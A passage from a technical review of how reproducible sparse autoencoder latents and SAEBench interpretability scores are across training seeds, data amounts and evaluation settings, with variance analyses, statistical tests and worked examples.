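This works out to 0.16 for Song and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M (m = 16,384, d = 768) and 0.10 for those on Gemma-2-2B (m = 65,536, d = 2,304). Their TopK results are far above both.

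When SAEs are trained less, the similarity between runs can be much closer to chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares every similarity score with the score for random directions. When SAEs were trained with a small compute budget on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the decoder directions more similar across runs, but the latents' activation patterns and effects became similar more slowly.

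In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, another ICML 2026 workshop paper, Liu tracked the similarity between TopK SAEs from different seeds as they trained on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random level of about 0.30. On one layer of the larger Pythia-410M, similarity reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every SAE size, given enough training.

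Liu also found that an early similarity score can be misleadingly high. Resampling, a common remedy for dead latents, gives them new weights during training. It raised similarity to 0.888 after 10 passes, which would have suggested excellent reproducibility, but the score later fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling.

Random directions are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because two SAEs trained on the same activations could learn similar directions even if the language model had learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents in those SAEs were stable across seeds, while SAEs on the trained model had a large group of stable latents over a wide range of cosine cutoffs. So most of the agreement on GPT-2 depends on what the language model learned, not just on the SAE's training procedure.

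### More training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. It uses Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, where "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, whatever the cosines:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
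|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Good reconstruction needed far less data. For one ReLU SAE with about 16,000 latents, loss recovered was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction could stop training at 5 million tokens, when most latents would still fail the strict test against the reference SAE.

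The BatchTopK result at 5 million tokens also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The mean decoder cosine was 0.454, several times the random level for a model of this size, but only 2.2% of latents counted as shared. Most latents had become recognizably similar to a latent from another run, but not similar enough to count as shared.

These percentages probably overstate the overlap that independent seeds would produce. In two of the three matched pairs of latents that the paper describes in detail, the latent has the same position in both SAEs (number 2,782 and number 1,507). With thousands of positions, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. The reference is also a single training run. Two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens from different seeds would also share less than 100% of their latents,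 so some of the remaining gap may not be due to the amount of data.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed at each amount of training, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of TopK latents that almost never reappeared across seeds fell at first, then settled at about 8%, so on GPT-2 more data reduced seed dependence but did not eliminate it.

### What the unstable latents are

Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable latents in their 96 SAEs to find out whether the latents that fail to reappear matter. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In the main TopK setting, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

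Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. When a language model wrote explanations of the latents, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively.

Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off random groups of latents and measured the damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. To make up for the difference in activity, they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. At the average rates above, four unstable latents would be active more often in total than one stable latent (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, against 0.44%), yet removing the unstable group did much less damage. So losing any one unstable latent in a retraining probably makes little difference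 to reconstruction, though it could matter a lot to someone whose conclusion rests on that latent.

The unstable latents also had some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the decoder directions effectively spread over in equal-sized groups of stable and unstable latents. The unstable latents covered about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 80%. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in other SAEs. This suggests that different runs describe the same region of activation space with different sets of latents, much like the two SAEs above that rebuilt v with different pairs.

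They reproduced the effect with artificial data that had 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small region is enough to make latents unstable. It is weaker evidence that crowding causes the instability in GPT-2, where the shared region has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions. A fair amount of overlap between runs would be expected anyway, because that is more than half of the whole space.

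Latents can also differ between runs without being wrong. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 latents to represent 80 true features. The 80 best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but PW-MCC between runs, which is calculated over all 160 latents, was only 0.77. With spare latents, each SAE can learn several good versions of one feature, and these versions vary from run to run.

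If stable latents account for most of an SAE's performance, an SAE made only of them should perform well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and trained the resulting SAE briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as a standard TopK SAE, with a higher autointerp score (0.850 against 0.818) and a lower TPP score at N = 20 (0.090 against 0.107). Some of its latents became less stable during this training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

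### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Two latents with a high cosine similarity point in similar directions but could still activate on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of matching latents in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one latent's contribution, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with the matching latent from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

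Li tested 2,560 matched pairs of latents in each of three setups, and 12% to 70% passed, depending on the setup. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched latents with those of an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed random. The SAEs were ReLU models trained on only 4,000 images, so these percentages may not hold for language models.

The test also shows how loose a cosine cutoff of 0.7 is. Li found that a cheaper comparison, made at the layer where the SAE sits, predicted the result correctly for all but 1.3% of pairs or fewer in each setup. It uses the same 25% limit, and the error is

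$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activation values across the images, and r is the ratio of the overall sizes of those values. If c and ρ are both 0.9 and r is 1, the error is 0.38 and the pair fails. If the latents activate in exactly the same pattern (ρ = 1), the smallest possible error is 1 − c², which is 0.51 at a cosine of 0.7. A pair needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87 to have any chance of passing.

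## Whether the same SAE design wins after retraining

Retraining an SAE replaces many of its latents, but its benchmark score could stay almost the same because the score averages over many tasks or latents. Someone choosing a design needs to know whether the better one still scores higher after retraining. If Matryoshka beats BatchTopK by 0.02 on one pair of SAEs but loses on a new pair trained from other seeds, the first result was specific to those two SAEs and doesn't show which design is better.

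### Four variants, three seeds each

Chanin tested this on small variations of one design, since researchers usually compare variations like these. The nested sets in a Matryoshka SAE normally have fixed sizes, but Chanin's version draws new sizes between 64 and the full 32,768 latents at every training step. It draws them uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a size between 64 and 128 is as likely as one between 16,384 and 32,768. The four variants draw one, two, three or four sizes per step (n = 1 to 4) and are otherwise identical.

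He trained each variant on Gemma-2-2B three times, using a different random seed and 300 million tokens each time, for a total of 12 training runs. He scored nine checkpoints from each run, spaced 30 million tokens apart, which gives 108 values for each of 34 scores. Many of these scores are the same metric at different settings, such as TPP with N from 2 to 500.

Three things can make these values differ: the variant, the training seed and the checkpoint. If $x_{v,s,t}$ is the score of variant v with seed s at checkpoint t, and a bar means an average over the missing letters, Chanin's three components are

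$$V_{\text{variant}} = \mathrm{Var}_v(\bar{x}_{v})$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{mean}_v\,\mathrm{Var}_s(\bar{x}_{v,s})$$

$$V_{\text{checkpoint}} = \mathrm{mean}_{v,s}\,\mathrm{Var}_t(x_{v,s,t})$$

He divides each by the sum of all three to get its share.

A small example has two SAE variants, each trained with two seeds and scored at two checkpoints. Variant A scores 0.70 and 0.72 with the first seed and 0.74 and 0.76 with the second. Variant B scores 0.71 and 0.73 with the first seed and 0.79 and 0.81 with the second. Averaging over checkpoints gives 0.71 and 0.75 for A and 0.72 and 0.80 for B, so the variants average 0.73 and 0.76. The variance is 0.00045 between variants, 0.0020 on average between seeds, and 0.0002 between checkpoints, which are 17%, 75% and 8% of their sum. B wins with both seeds, but the score varies far more between seeds than between variants.

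### Seven scores pass Chanin's bar

Even if the variants were equally good, their averages would differ by chance, which would put the variant share above zero. To measure this effect, Chanin simulated 5,000 panels, each with 108 independent random values. The variant share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of them, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand. He therefore counts a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that the variants differ, and a share between 0.10 and 0.20 as weak evidence.

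Seven of the 34 scores pass the 0.20 threshold. Four are from SAEBench's core measurements: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, and the fraction of latents that are ever active. The first three measure nearly the same thing. The other three passing scores are sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and RAVEL disentangle. Another 12 scores are in the weak range, and 15 are below 0.10.

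The simulation doesn't account for the dependence between the nine checkpoints of one run, which share the same starting weights and data order. A lucky seed can raise all nine scores together, and averaging over checkpoints won't remove that effect. In the small example above, seed noise alone would be expected to produce a variance of 0.0020 / 2 = 0.0010 between two equally good variants. The observed variance was 0.00045, less than half of that, yet the 17% share would count as weak evidence on Chanin's scale.

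If a score depended only on the training seed, its variant share would pass the 0.20 threshold about 55% of the time with four variants and three seeds.

### Testing the variants against seed noise

A better test compares the variants with the spread between seeds. Averaging three runs leaves a third of the seed variance, so if the variants are equally good, $V_{\text{variant}}$ should be about a third of $V_{\text{seed}}$. The ratio

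$$F = \frac{3\,V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{seed}}}$$

should then be around 1. With normally distributed noise, it follows an F distribution with 3 and 8 degrees of freedom (four variants minus one, and two for each variant's three seeds), and exceeds 4.07 only 5% of the time. The test uses only the averages of whole runs, so it doesn't matter how closely the checkpoints within a run resemble each other.

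Chanin doesn't report this test, but his published shares are enough to calculate it, since the total variance cancels out. These are the results for 13 of the 34 scores:

| Score | Variant share | Seed share | Checkpoint share | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | over 200 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 15 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10.1 |
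| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 9.0 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8.3 |
| TPP, N = 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 6.4 |
| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 4.4 |
| Prediction loss | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 4.0 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
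| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

RAVEL disentangle no longer passes, because equally good variants would produce an F of 2.9 or more about 10% of the time. The two sae-probes scores still pass, since equally good variants would produce F values as large as theirs less than 1% of the time.

Some scores with low variant shares now pass. KL divergence, which measures how much the rebuilt activation changes the language model's predictions, has a variant share of only 0.12, but results agree closely across seeds. Most of its variance is between checkpoints, and much of that is probably improvement during training. TPP with N = 500 is similar, but its score falls during training, so a repeatable difference between variants on this score is not a good reason to prefer one of them.

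The opposite is true for SCR with N = 20. Its variant share of 0.15 is weak evidence on Chanin's scale, but that is below the share of about 0.23 that chance alone would produce with a seed share of 0.68.

Nine scores clearly pass: the four core measurements from Chanin's list, KL divergence, sae-probes with k = 1 and k = 5, and TPP with N = 2 and N = 500. Another 23 fail. Autointerp and prediction loss are too close to the cutoff to classify, because the shares have only two decimals.

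Chanin doesn't say whether his variances divide by the number of values or, as assumed here, by that number minus one. The probabilities from his simulation fit the second option, because the first would give a probability of about 1% instead of 2% for shares above 0.10. If he used the first, the 3 in the formula would become 8/3 and autointerp's F would drop to 3.9, below the cutoff, but the nine clear passes would still pass.

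Testing 34 scores at the 5% level produces one or two passes by chance on average. A strict correction for this would raise the cutoff to about 14, and only the four core measurements certainly exceed that. TPP with N = 2 is the least convincing of the nine.

Failing the test is weak evidence that the variants are equal, because with only three seeds the test can easily miss a real difference. For an 80% chance of passing, the standard deviation of the variants' true averages would need to be about 1.9 times that of the seed noise. The test may also be too strict, because Chanin used the same three seeds for every variant. If a seed that raises one variant's score tends to raise the others' too, some of the noise cancels when the variants are compared. Checking this would require the scores of the individual runs, which his tables don't include.

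### How often the winner changes

Chanin also recorded which variant scored best with each seed. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR with N = 10, TPP with N = 10 and sparse probing with k = 1, a different variant scored best with each seed. He concludes that if someone runs these benchmarks once on similar SAEs, the winner depends mostly on the seed.

The count of nine is lower than expected by chance. If every winner were picked at random from the four variants, the three seeds would produce three different winners with probability 24/64, or about 0.38, which works out to about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin makes the same point about the probability for a single score and treats the count as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

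There were also nine scores where the same variant won with all three seeds, against about two expected by chance. Most of these are core measurements, which overlap a lot, so they amount to fewer than nine separate results.

Rankings of all four variants show a similar pattern. Chanin compared the rankings from different seeds using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. The average correlation was 1.00 for mean squared error, 0.67 for sae-probes with k = 1 or k = 5, 0.20 for RAVEL disentangle and −0.20 for SCR with N = 10. The negative value is probably due to chance, since random rankings would give an average correlation below zero more than half the time.

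The same design can win with every seed, but which design wins can still depend on the score. The n = 1 design had the best mean squared error with every seed, while n = 2 had the best sae-probes score at k = 5 with every seed. Across the less noisy scores on this panel, the average correlation between two scores' rankings was 0.08. The correlation between sparse probing rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 was −0.4.

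### Four very different SAEs

Rankings from different scores agree more when the SAEs differ more. Chanin trained a second panel of four SAEs, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at each of K = 50 and K = 100, for 1.5 billion tokens each. On this panel, the average correlation between two scores' rankings was 0.44.

He ranked the scores by a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores after the first 100 million tokens. The noise is how much a score varies between checkpoints, after subtracting a smooth curve for each SAE so that steady improvement doesn't count as noise.

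| Score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 to 16 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0–3.9 |
| Sparse probing, k = 10 | 2.8 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Autointerp | 1.8 |
| SCR, N = 50 to 500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1–1.6 |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 |
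| RAVEL isolation | 0.7 |

If the noise and the true differences are both normally distributed, the better of two SAEs scores higher about 75% of the time at a ratio of 1 and about 85% at a ratio of 2. Chanin describes picking a winner from one checkpoint as roughly a coin flip when the ratio is 2 or less, which is too pessimistic for a choice between two SAEs.

But these ratios leave out training-seed noise, because each SAE in this panel comes from a single training run. On the Matryoshka panel, the seed variance of SCR with N = 20 was four times its checkpoint variance. If the same were true here, the total noise would be √5 times as large, and a ratio of 3.7 would fall to about 1.7. For sae-probes with k = 1, the seed variance was only about an eighth of the checkpoint variance, so the ratio would barely change. The real gap between sae-probes and SCR is therefore probably wider than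 the table shows.

Chanin considers one seed broadly sufficient for this panel because the SAEs are so different from one another. That is reasonable for sae-probes and the core measurements, but less so for SCR.

With ordinary language model benchmarks, people can often estimate seed noise without retraining. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run tracked the variation between models with different starting weights (R² = 0.82) or data orders (R² = 0.86). Checkpoints are a poor substitute for new seeds on Chanin's Matryoshka panel, where the ratio of seed variance to checkpoint variance ranges from about 0.01 for TPP with N = 500 to 4 for SCR with N = 20. Part of this range comes from trends during training, which he did not remove on that panel.

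### Whether sae-probes noise comes from training

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a more recent experiment by chanind-goodfire from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a different account of the noise in sae-probes. It compared ways to train SAEs with less precise arithmetic, mostly with three seeds each. The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random positive text above a random negative one. The scores of full-precision SAEs that differed only in seed had a spread of 0.0056 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.0040 on Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model. Storing part of the training state in 8 bits lowered the score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, well within the spread for each model.

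Two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084 in sparse probing AUROC, although their explained variance differed by only about 0.0001. The source concludes that most of the variation comes from fitting the classifiers, not from training the SAE. This doesn't follow, because two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with quite different latents, and sparse probing depends on individual latents. Chanin's repeat evaluations of fixed SAEs are also evidence against it. Their standard deviations on sae-probes were 0.001 to 0.003, so a gap of 0.0084 from evaluation alone would be unusual, though he measured accuracy rather than AUROC. Evaluating each of the two SAEs several times would show whether the gap comes mostly from training or from fitting the classifiers.

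The spread may also depend on the design. In the same experiments, it was 0.0005 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.0030 for BatchTopK SAEs. The small spread for Matryoshka is why an effect of 0.0061 from 8-bit training stood out there. The comparison between designs is uncertain because each had only three seeds. If the spreads are standard deviations, two equally noisy designs would produce a ratio at least this large about 6% of the time.

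### More training runs or more evaluations

Whether to train again or evaluate again depends on which kind of noise is larger, and a study needs repeats of both to find out. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which studies AI agents that improve themselves, evaluates the result of each run M times. It takes the variance between the runs' averages and subtracts the evaluation noise still left in them:

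$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \mathrm{Var}(\text{run averages}) - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{M}$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the variance between evaluations of the same run, and $\hat{\tau}^2$ is the estimated variance between runs. For example, suppose three SAEs, each evaluated twice, have mean scores of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, and the evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 0.010. Then $\hat{\tau}^2$ is 0.00040 − 0.00005 = 0.00035, a standard deviation of about 0.019. The estimate can be negative, as it was for 9 of 117 configurations in that paper, and is then set to zero. Chanin evaluated each checkpoint once, so his seed component also contains some evaluation noise.

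Once both variances are known, a formula from Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, shows what a larger study would achieve. Without the terms that apply only to the game maps in that paper, the variance of a design's average over n training runs with r evaluations each is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nr}$$

More training runs shrink both terms, while more evaluations shrink only the second.

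Suppose a score has a training-seed standard deviation of 0.020 and an evaluation standard deviation of 0.008. The first number is made up, since Chanin reports seed noise only as a share. The second is what he measured for SCR with N = 10 on the larger Gemma SAE. A training run on his Matryoshka panel took about 3 hours on an H100, and an SCR evaluation takes about half an hour.

| Training runs | Evaluations per run | H100 hours | Standard deviation of the average |
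|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.0215 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.0202 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.0152 |
| 1 | 29 | 17.5 | 0.0201 |
| 5 | 1 | 17.5 | 0.0096 |

Five training runs take the same 17.5 hours as 29 evaluations of one SAE, but the training runs halve the error, while the repeated evaluations hardly reduce it. Evaluating that SAE more times can't bring the standard deviation below 0.020.

Image generation offers a real example of this limit. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator from 25 seeds and scored each copy on ten sets of generated images. The score averaged 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.438 between copies and 0.137 between sets from the same copy. Training longer or using a larger model hardly reduced the relative spread between copies.

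The best number of evaluations per run also depends on cost. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest at about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c_T\,\sigma^2}{c_E\,\tau^2}}$$

where $c_T$ is the cost of a training run and $c_E$ the cost of an evaluation. In the SCR example, this gives √(6 × 0.16), or 0.98, so one evaluation per run is enough. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the answer would be about six.

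Evaluation noise causes most of the variance in some scores. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca trained game-playing agents from 30 seeds and re-evaluated each one three times. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance between runs in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned its task. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points would take about a hundred seeds with that verdict, but about ten with the agents' final success rate. Switching to the success rate saved far more work than repeating the yes-or-no evaluation would have.

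Small gaps between SAE designs can need a lot of training runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, with separate seeds for the two designs, the number of runs per design is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/r)}{\delta^2}$$

With the SCR numbers above, detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about three training runs per design, though the formula underestimates the runs needed when the number is this small. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes 19 runs per design, or about 133 H100 hours for both designs. Evaluating every SAE ten times would cut the 19 runs to 16 but raise the total to 256 hours. Using smaller SAEs would cost much less. At the price Karvonen gave for short training runs, training 38 SAEs would cost less than ten dollars, and evaluation would make up most of the total cost.

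## Datasets, settings and software: why two teams get different numbers

To reproduce another team's benchmark score with the same SAE, a researcher has to use the same texts, pick latents by the same rule, train classifiers with the same settings and run compatible software. Some of these choices change a score much more than a new seed does, but reseed noise doesn't include their effect because one team's repeat runs all share the same choices.

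### Sparse probing, step by step

SAEBench takes its 35 sparse probing tasks from five datasets: biographies (to predict a profession), Amazon reviews (product category and sentiment), European Parliament proceedings (language), GitHub code (programming language) and AG News articles (topic). For each task, the evaluation goes through these steps:

1. Cut each text to 128 tokens. For code, it skips the first 150 characters, which often contain a license notice.
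2. Run the language model and the SAE on the text, ignoring the special tokens that mark its beginning, its end and any padding, because some SAEs never saw those tokens in training.
3. Average each latent's value over the remaining tokens, so that every text has one number per latent.
4. Find the k latents whose average differs most between positive and negative texts.
5. Train a logistic regression classifier on those k numbers and measure its accuracy on new texts.

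A team could reasonably do any of these steps differently. In step 3, for instance, suppose one latent has a value of 50 on one token out of 100 and 0 on the rest, while another has a value of 1 on all 100. Their averages are 0.5 and 1, but their maximums are 50 and 1. A team that used the maximum could therefore end up with different latents in step 4. The SAEBench team tried both and kept the average, which gave slightly higher accuracy.

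Accuracy depends heavily on k, the number of latents used. On the smaller Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin's average accuracy was 0.756 with one latent, 0.804 with two and 0.871 with five, so two papers could report 0.76 and 0.87 for the same SAE. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1 because one latent per concept is ideal for a human reader, but they note that a model may spread a concept over several latents.

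### Why sae-probes is steadier

The sae-probes version differs from the default in its 113 datasets and its cross-validated L1 penalty. These are Chanin's standard deviations over five evaluations of each SAE:

| SAE | Default, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 1 | Default, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 65,000 latents | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
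| GPT-2 small | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Averaging over more datasets should explain much of the difference. If each task's score has standard deviation σ and the n tasks are independent, their average has standard deviation σ/√n. But the 35 default tasks come from only five datasets, about seven tasks each, and tasks from one dataset can share texts. If the errors of two such tasks have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

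$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + 6\rho}{35}}$$

Suppose the score on a single task has a standard deviation σ of 0.03. If tasks from the same dataset are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the default sparse probing average has a standard deviation of 0.0051. If they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), each dataset counts as a single task, and the standard deviation rises to 0.0134. For the 113 independent datasets in sae-probes, it is 0.0028. Default sparse probing should therefore be 1.8 to 4.8 times as noisy as sae-probes, if single tasks are equally noisy in both.

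The measured ratios at k = 1 range from 1 on the Llama SAE to between 6 and 9 on the larger Gemma SAE. Five runs give very rough standard deviations, so a true ratio of 3 could easily be measured as anything from 1 to 9. The data are therefore consistent with the averaging explanation, but they can't rule out others.

Cross-validation probably helps less at k = 1, where the classifier has only one weight and one offset and can't overfit much. Chanin credits both changes but doesn't report testing them separately, so it isn't clear how much steadier adding datasets alone would make the default version. Adding datasets also doesn't help with errors that are the same in every run, such as wrong labels.

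### SCR and TPP

SCR uses eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the misleading signal. The other four are pairs of product categories, such as software and electronics, with the reviewer's sentiment as the misleading signal.

The choice of class pairs affects the noise as well as the score, because SCR is the share of the accuracy lost to the bias that is regained, and the size of that loss differs between pairs. Regaining another 0.01 in accuracy raises SCR by 0.033 if the bias lowers the classifier's accuracy by 0.30, but by 0.10 if the bias lowers it by only 0.10.

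Descriptions of how SCR picks its latents also differ. The published SAEBench procedure trains a classifier to predict the misleading signal and ranks latents by how much they contribute to the classifier's output. Chanin's appendix describes a simpler rule that ranks latents by how much their average value differs between the two groups, for example between texts about women and texts about men.

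These rules can rank latents differently. Suppose latent A is 5 units higher on average in texts about women, and each unit adds 0.1 to the classifier's output. Latent B is 2 units higher, and each unit adds 0.8. The simpler rule ranks A first because its difference is larger. The published rule multiplies the two numbers, which gives 0.5 for A and 1.6 for B, so it ranks B first. Chanin ran the SAEBench code, so his scores probably follow the published rule, but someone who wrote new code from his description could get different scores.

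The classifier's training also affects the score. SAEBench uses an L1 penalty of 0.001 and makes 20 passes through 4,000 texts in batches of 16, which comes to 5,000 updates. Batches of 64 would reduce that to about 1,250, so a team that enlarges the batch to save time also trains the classifier less, unless it adds passes. Chanin found that the batch size also changes how closely SCR tracks true quality on artificial data.

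TPP shares these training settings and uses five professions and five product categories. It ranks latents by their signed contribution, so it selects only those that support a class, while SCR ignores the sign. Chanin's appendix also differs from the published procedure here. It describes a group of four professions and classifiers trained on the SAE's latents instead of the language model's activations.

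The published TPP formula subtracts each classifier's original accuracy from its accuracy after the latents are turned off, so a drop in accuracy counts as negative. A team that applies the formula as written will get −0.18 when the score should be 0.18. Published TPP scores are positive for SAEs that separate classes well, so the code must use the opposite sign.

Both metrics also need a rule for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. SAEBench adds this error back after switching latents off, so that nothing else about the activation changes.

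### RAVEL

RAVEL edits facts about cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel Prize winners (country of birth, field and gender). The evaluation first tests the language model on many entities and sentence templates, then keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model performs best, since editing a fact that the model gets wrong would show little.

SAEBench's version of RAVEL trains a mask to pick which latent values to copy. Half of the training examples reward the intended change, and the other half reward preserving other attributes. If a name takes up several tokens, the edit applies only to the last one. The original RAVEL benchmark chose latents with a linear classifier instead, so its scores aren't directly comparable with SAEBench's.

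Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL in SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error. The team found that adding it back often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. That is five times 0.004, the smallest reliable difference for the larger Gemma SAE.

SAEBench hard-codes the RAVEL entities and templates for Gemma-2-2B. A team working on another language model has to build its own lists. Because different models know different facts, the team's RAVEL score would come from different questions.

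A software update also broke RAVEL. SAEBench reads Gemma's activations through the transformers library, and its code takes them from the first item of the tuple (a short list) that each layer returns. Chanin found that in version 5.6.2 of the library, the layer returns the activations directly. Every RAVEL run then crashes, apparently because the code selects the first text in the batch instead, which leaves an array with too few dimensions. He patched the code to get his results. An update that changed the activations slightly without causing a crash could alter scores without anyone noticing.

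### Repeating published scores

This table gives Chanin's full comparison with the SAEBench team's published scores for the smaller Gemma Scope SAE. The last column is the largest gap that reseeding alone would normally produce between his five-run average and a single published run. It equals his standard deviation multiplied by about 3.04, which is 2.776 × √(1 + 1/5).

| Metric | Chanin's average | Published | Difference | Largest gap expected |
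|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.756 | 0.760 | −0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.871 | 0.878 | −0.007 | 0.012 |
| TPP, N = 2 | 0.009 | 0.009 | +0.001 | 0.003 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.037 | 0.025 | +0.012 | 0.046 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.138 | 0.140 | −0.002 | 0.076 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.400 | 0.394 | +0.005 | 0.018 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.287 | 0.284 | +0.004 | 0.027 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.302 | 0.344 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
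| Autointerp | 0.820 | 0.828 | −0.008 | 0.009 |

All the differences are within 0.012 except the one for SCR with N = 500. Chanin describes every difference as well within his own standard deviation, but those for SCR with N = 500, sparse probing with k = 5 and autointerp are not. All nine are within the limits in the last column, which allow for noise in both numbers, though the autointerp difference is only just within its limit.

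This is a fairly easy test of reproducibility, because Chanin co-wrote SAEBench and used its code and default settings. It shows that the same procedure gives the same numbers when others run it, but not that a team working from the paper alone would get them. The comparison also leaves out sae-probes and RAVEL.

Changing the setup had a much larger effect. To save computing time in one experiment, Chanin ran sparse probing on three of its eight groups of classes, SCR on four of its eight pairs, and autointerp on 200 latents instead of 1,000. The same SAE's SCR score with N = 10 fell from 0.287 to 0.208, its autointerp score from 0.820 to 0.790, and its sparse probing score with k = 5 from 0.871 to 0.858.

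The four SCR pairs Chanin kept were all pairs of professions, and this SAE scored 0.208 on them, compared with 0.287 on the full set of eight. If the full score weights all eight pairs equally, the four product pairs must average about 0.366. So SCR for this SAE depends heavily on whether the task is to remove gender from biographies or sentiment from reviews. Chanin used the reduced setup only to compare SAEs with each other, which is a fair use of it, but comparing his 0.208 with another paper's full SCR score would be misleading.

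The sae-probes accuracy with k = 5 is 0.881 in the same experiment but 0.806 in his main results, although he lists no change to that evaluation. The gap is many times the reseed noise of 0.001. One of the tables may use a different measure by mistake, since sae-probes also calculates AUC and F1 scores, or the experiment may have used fewer datasets.

### When the metric changes the winner

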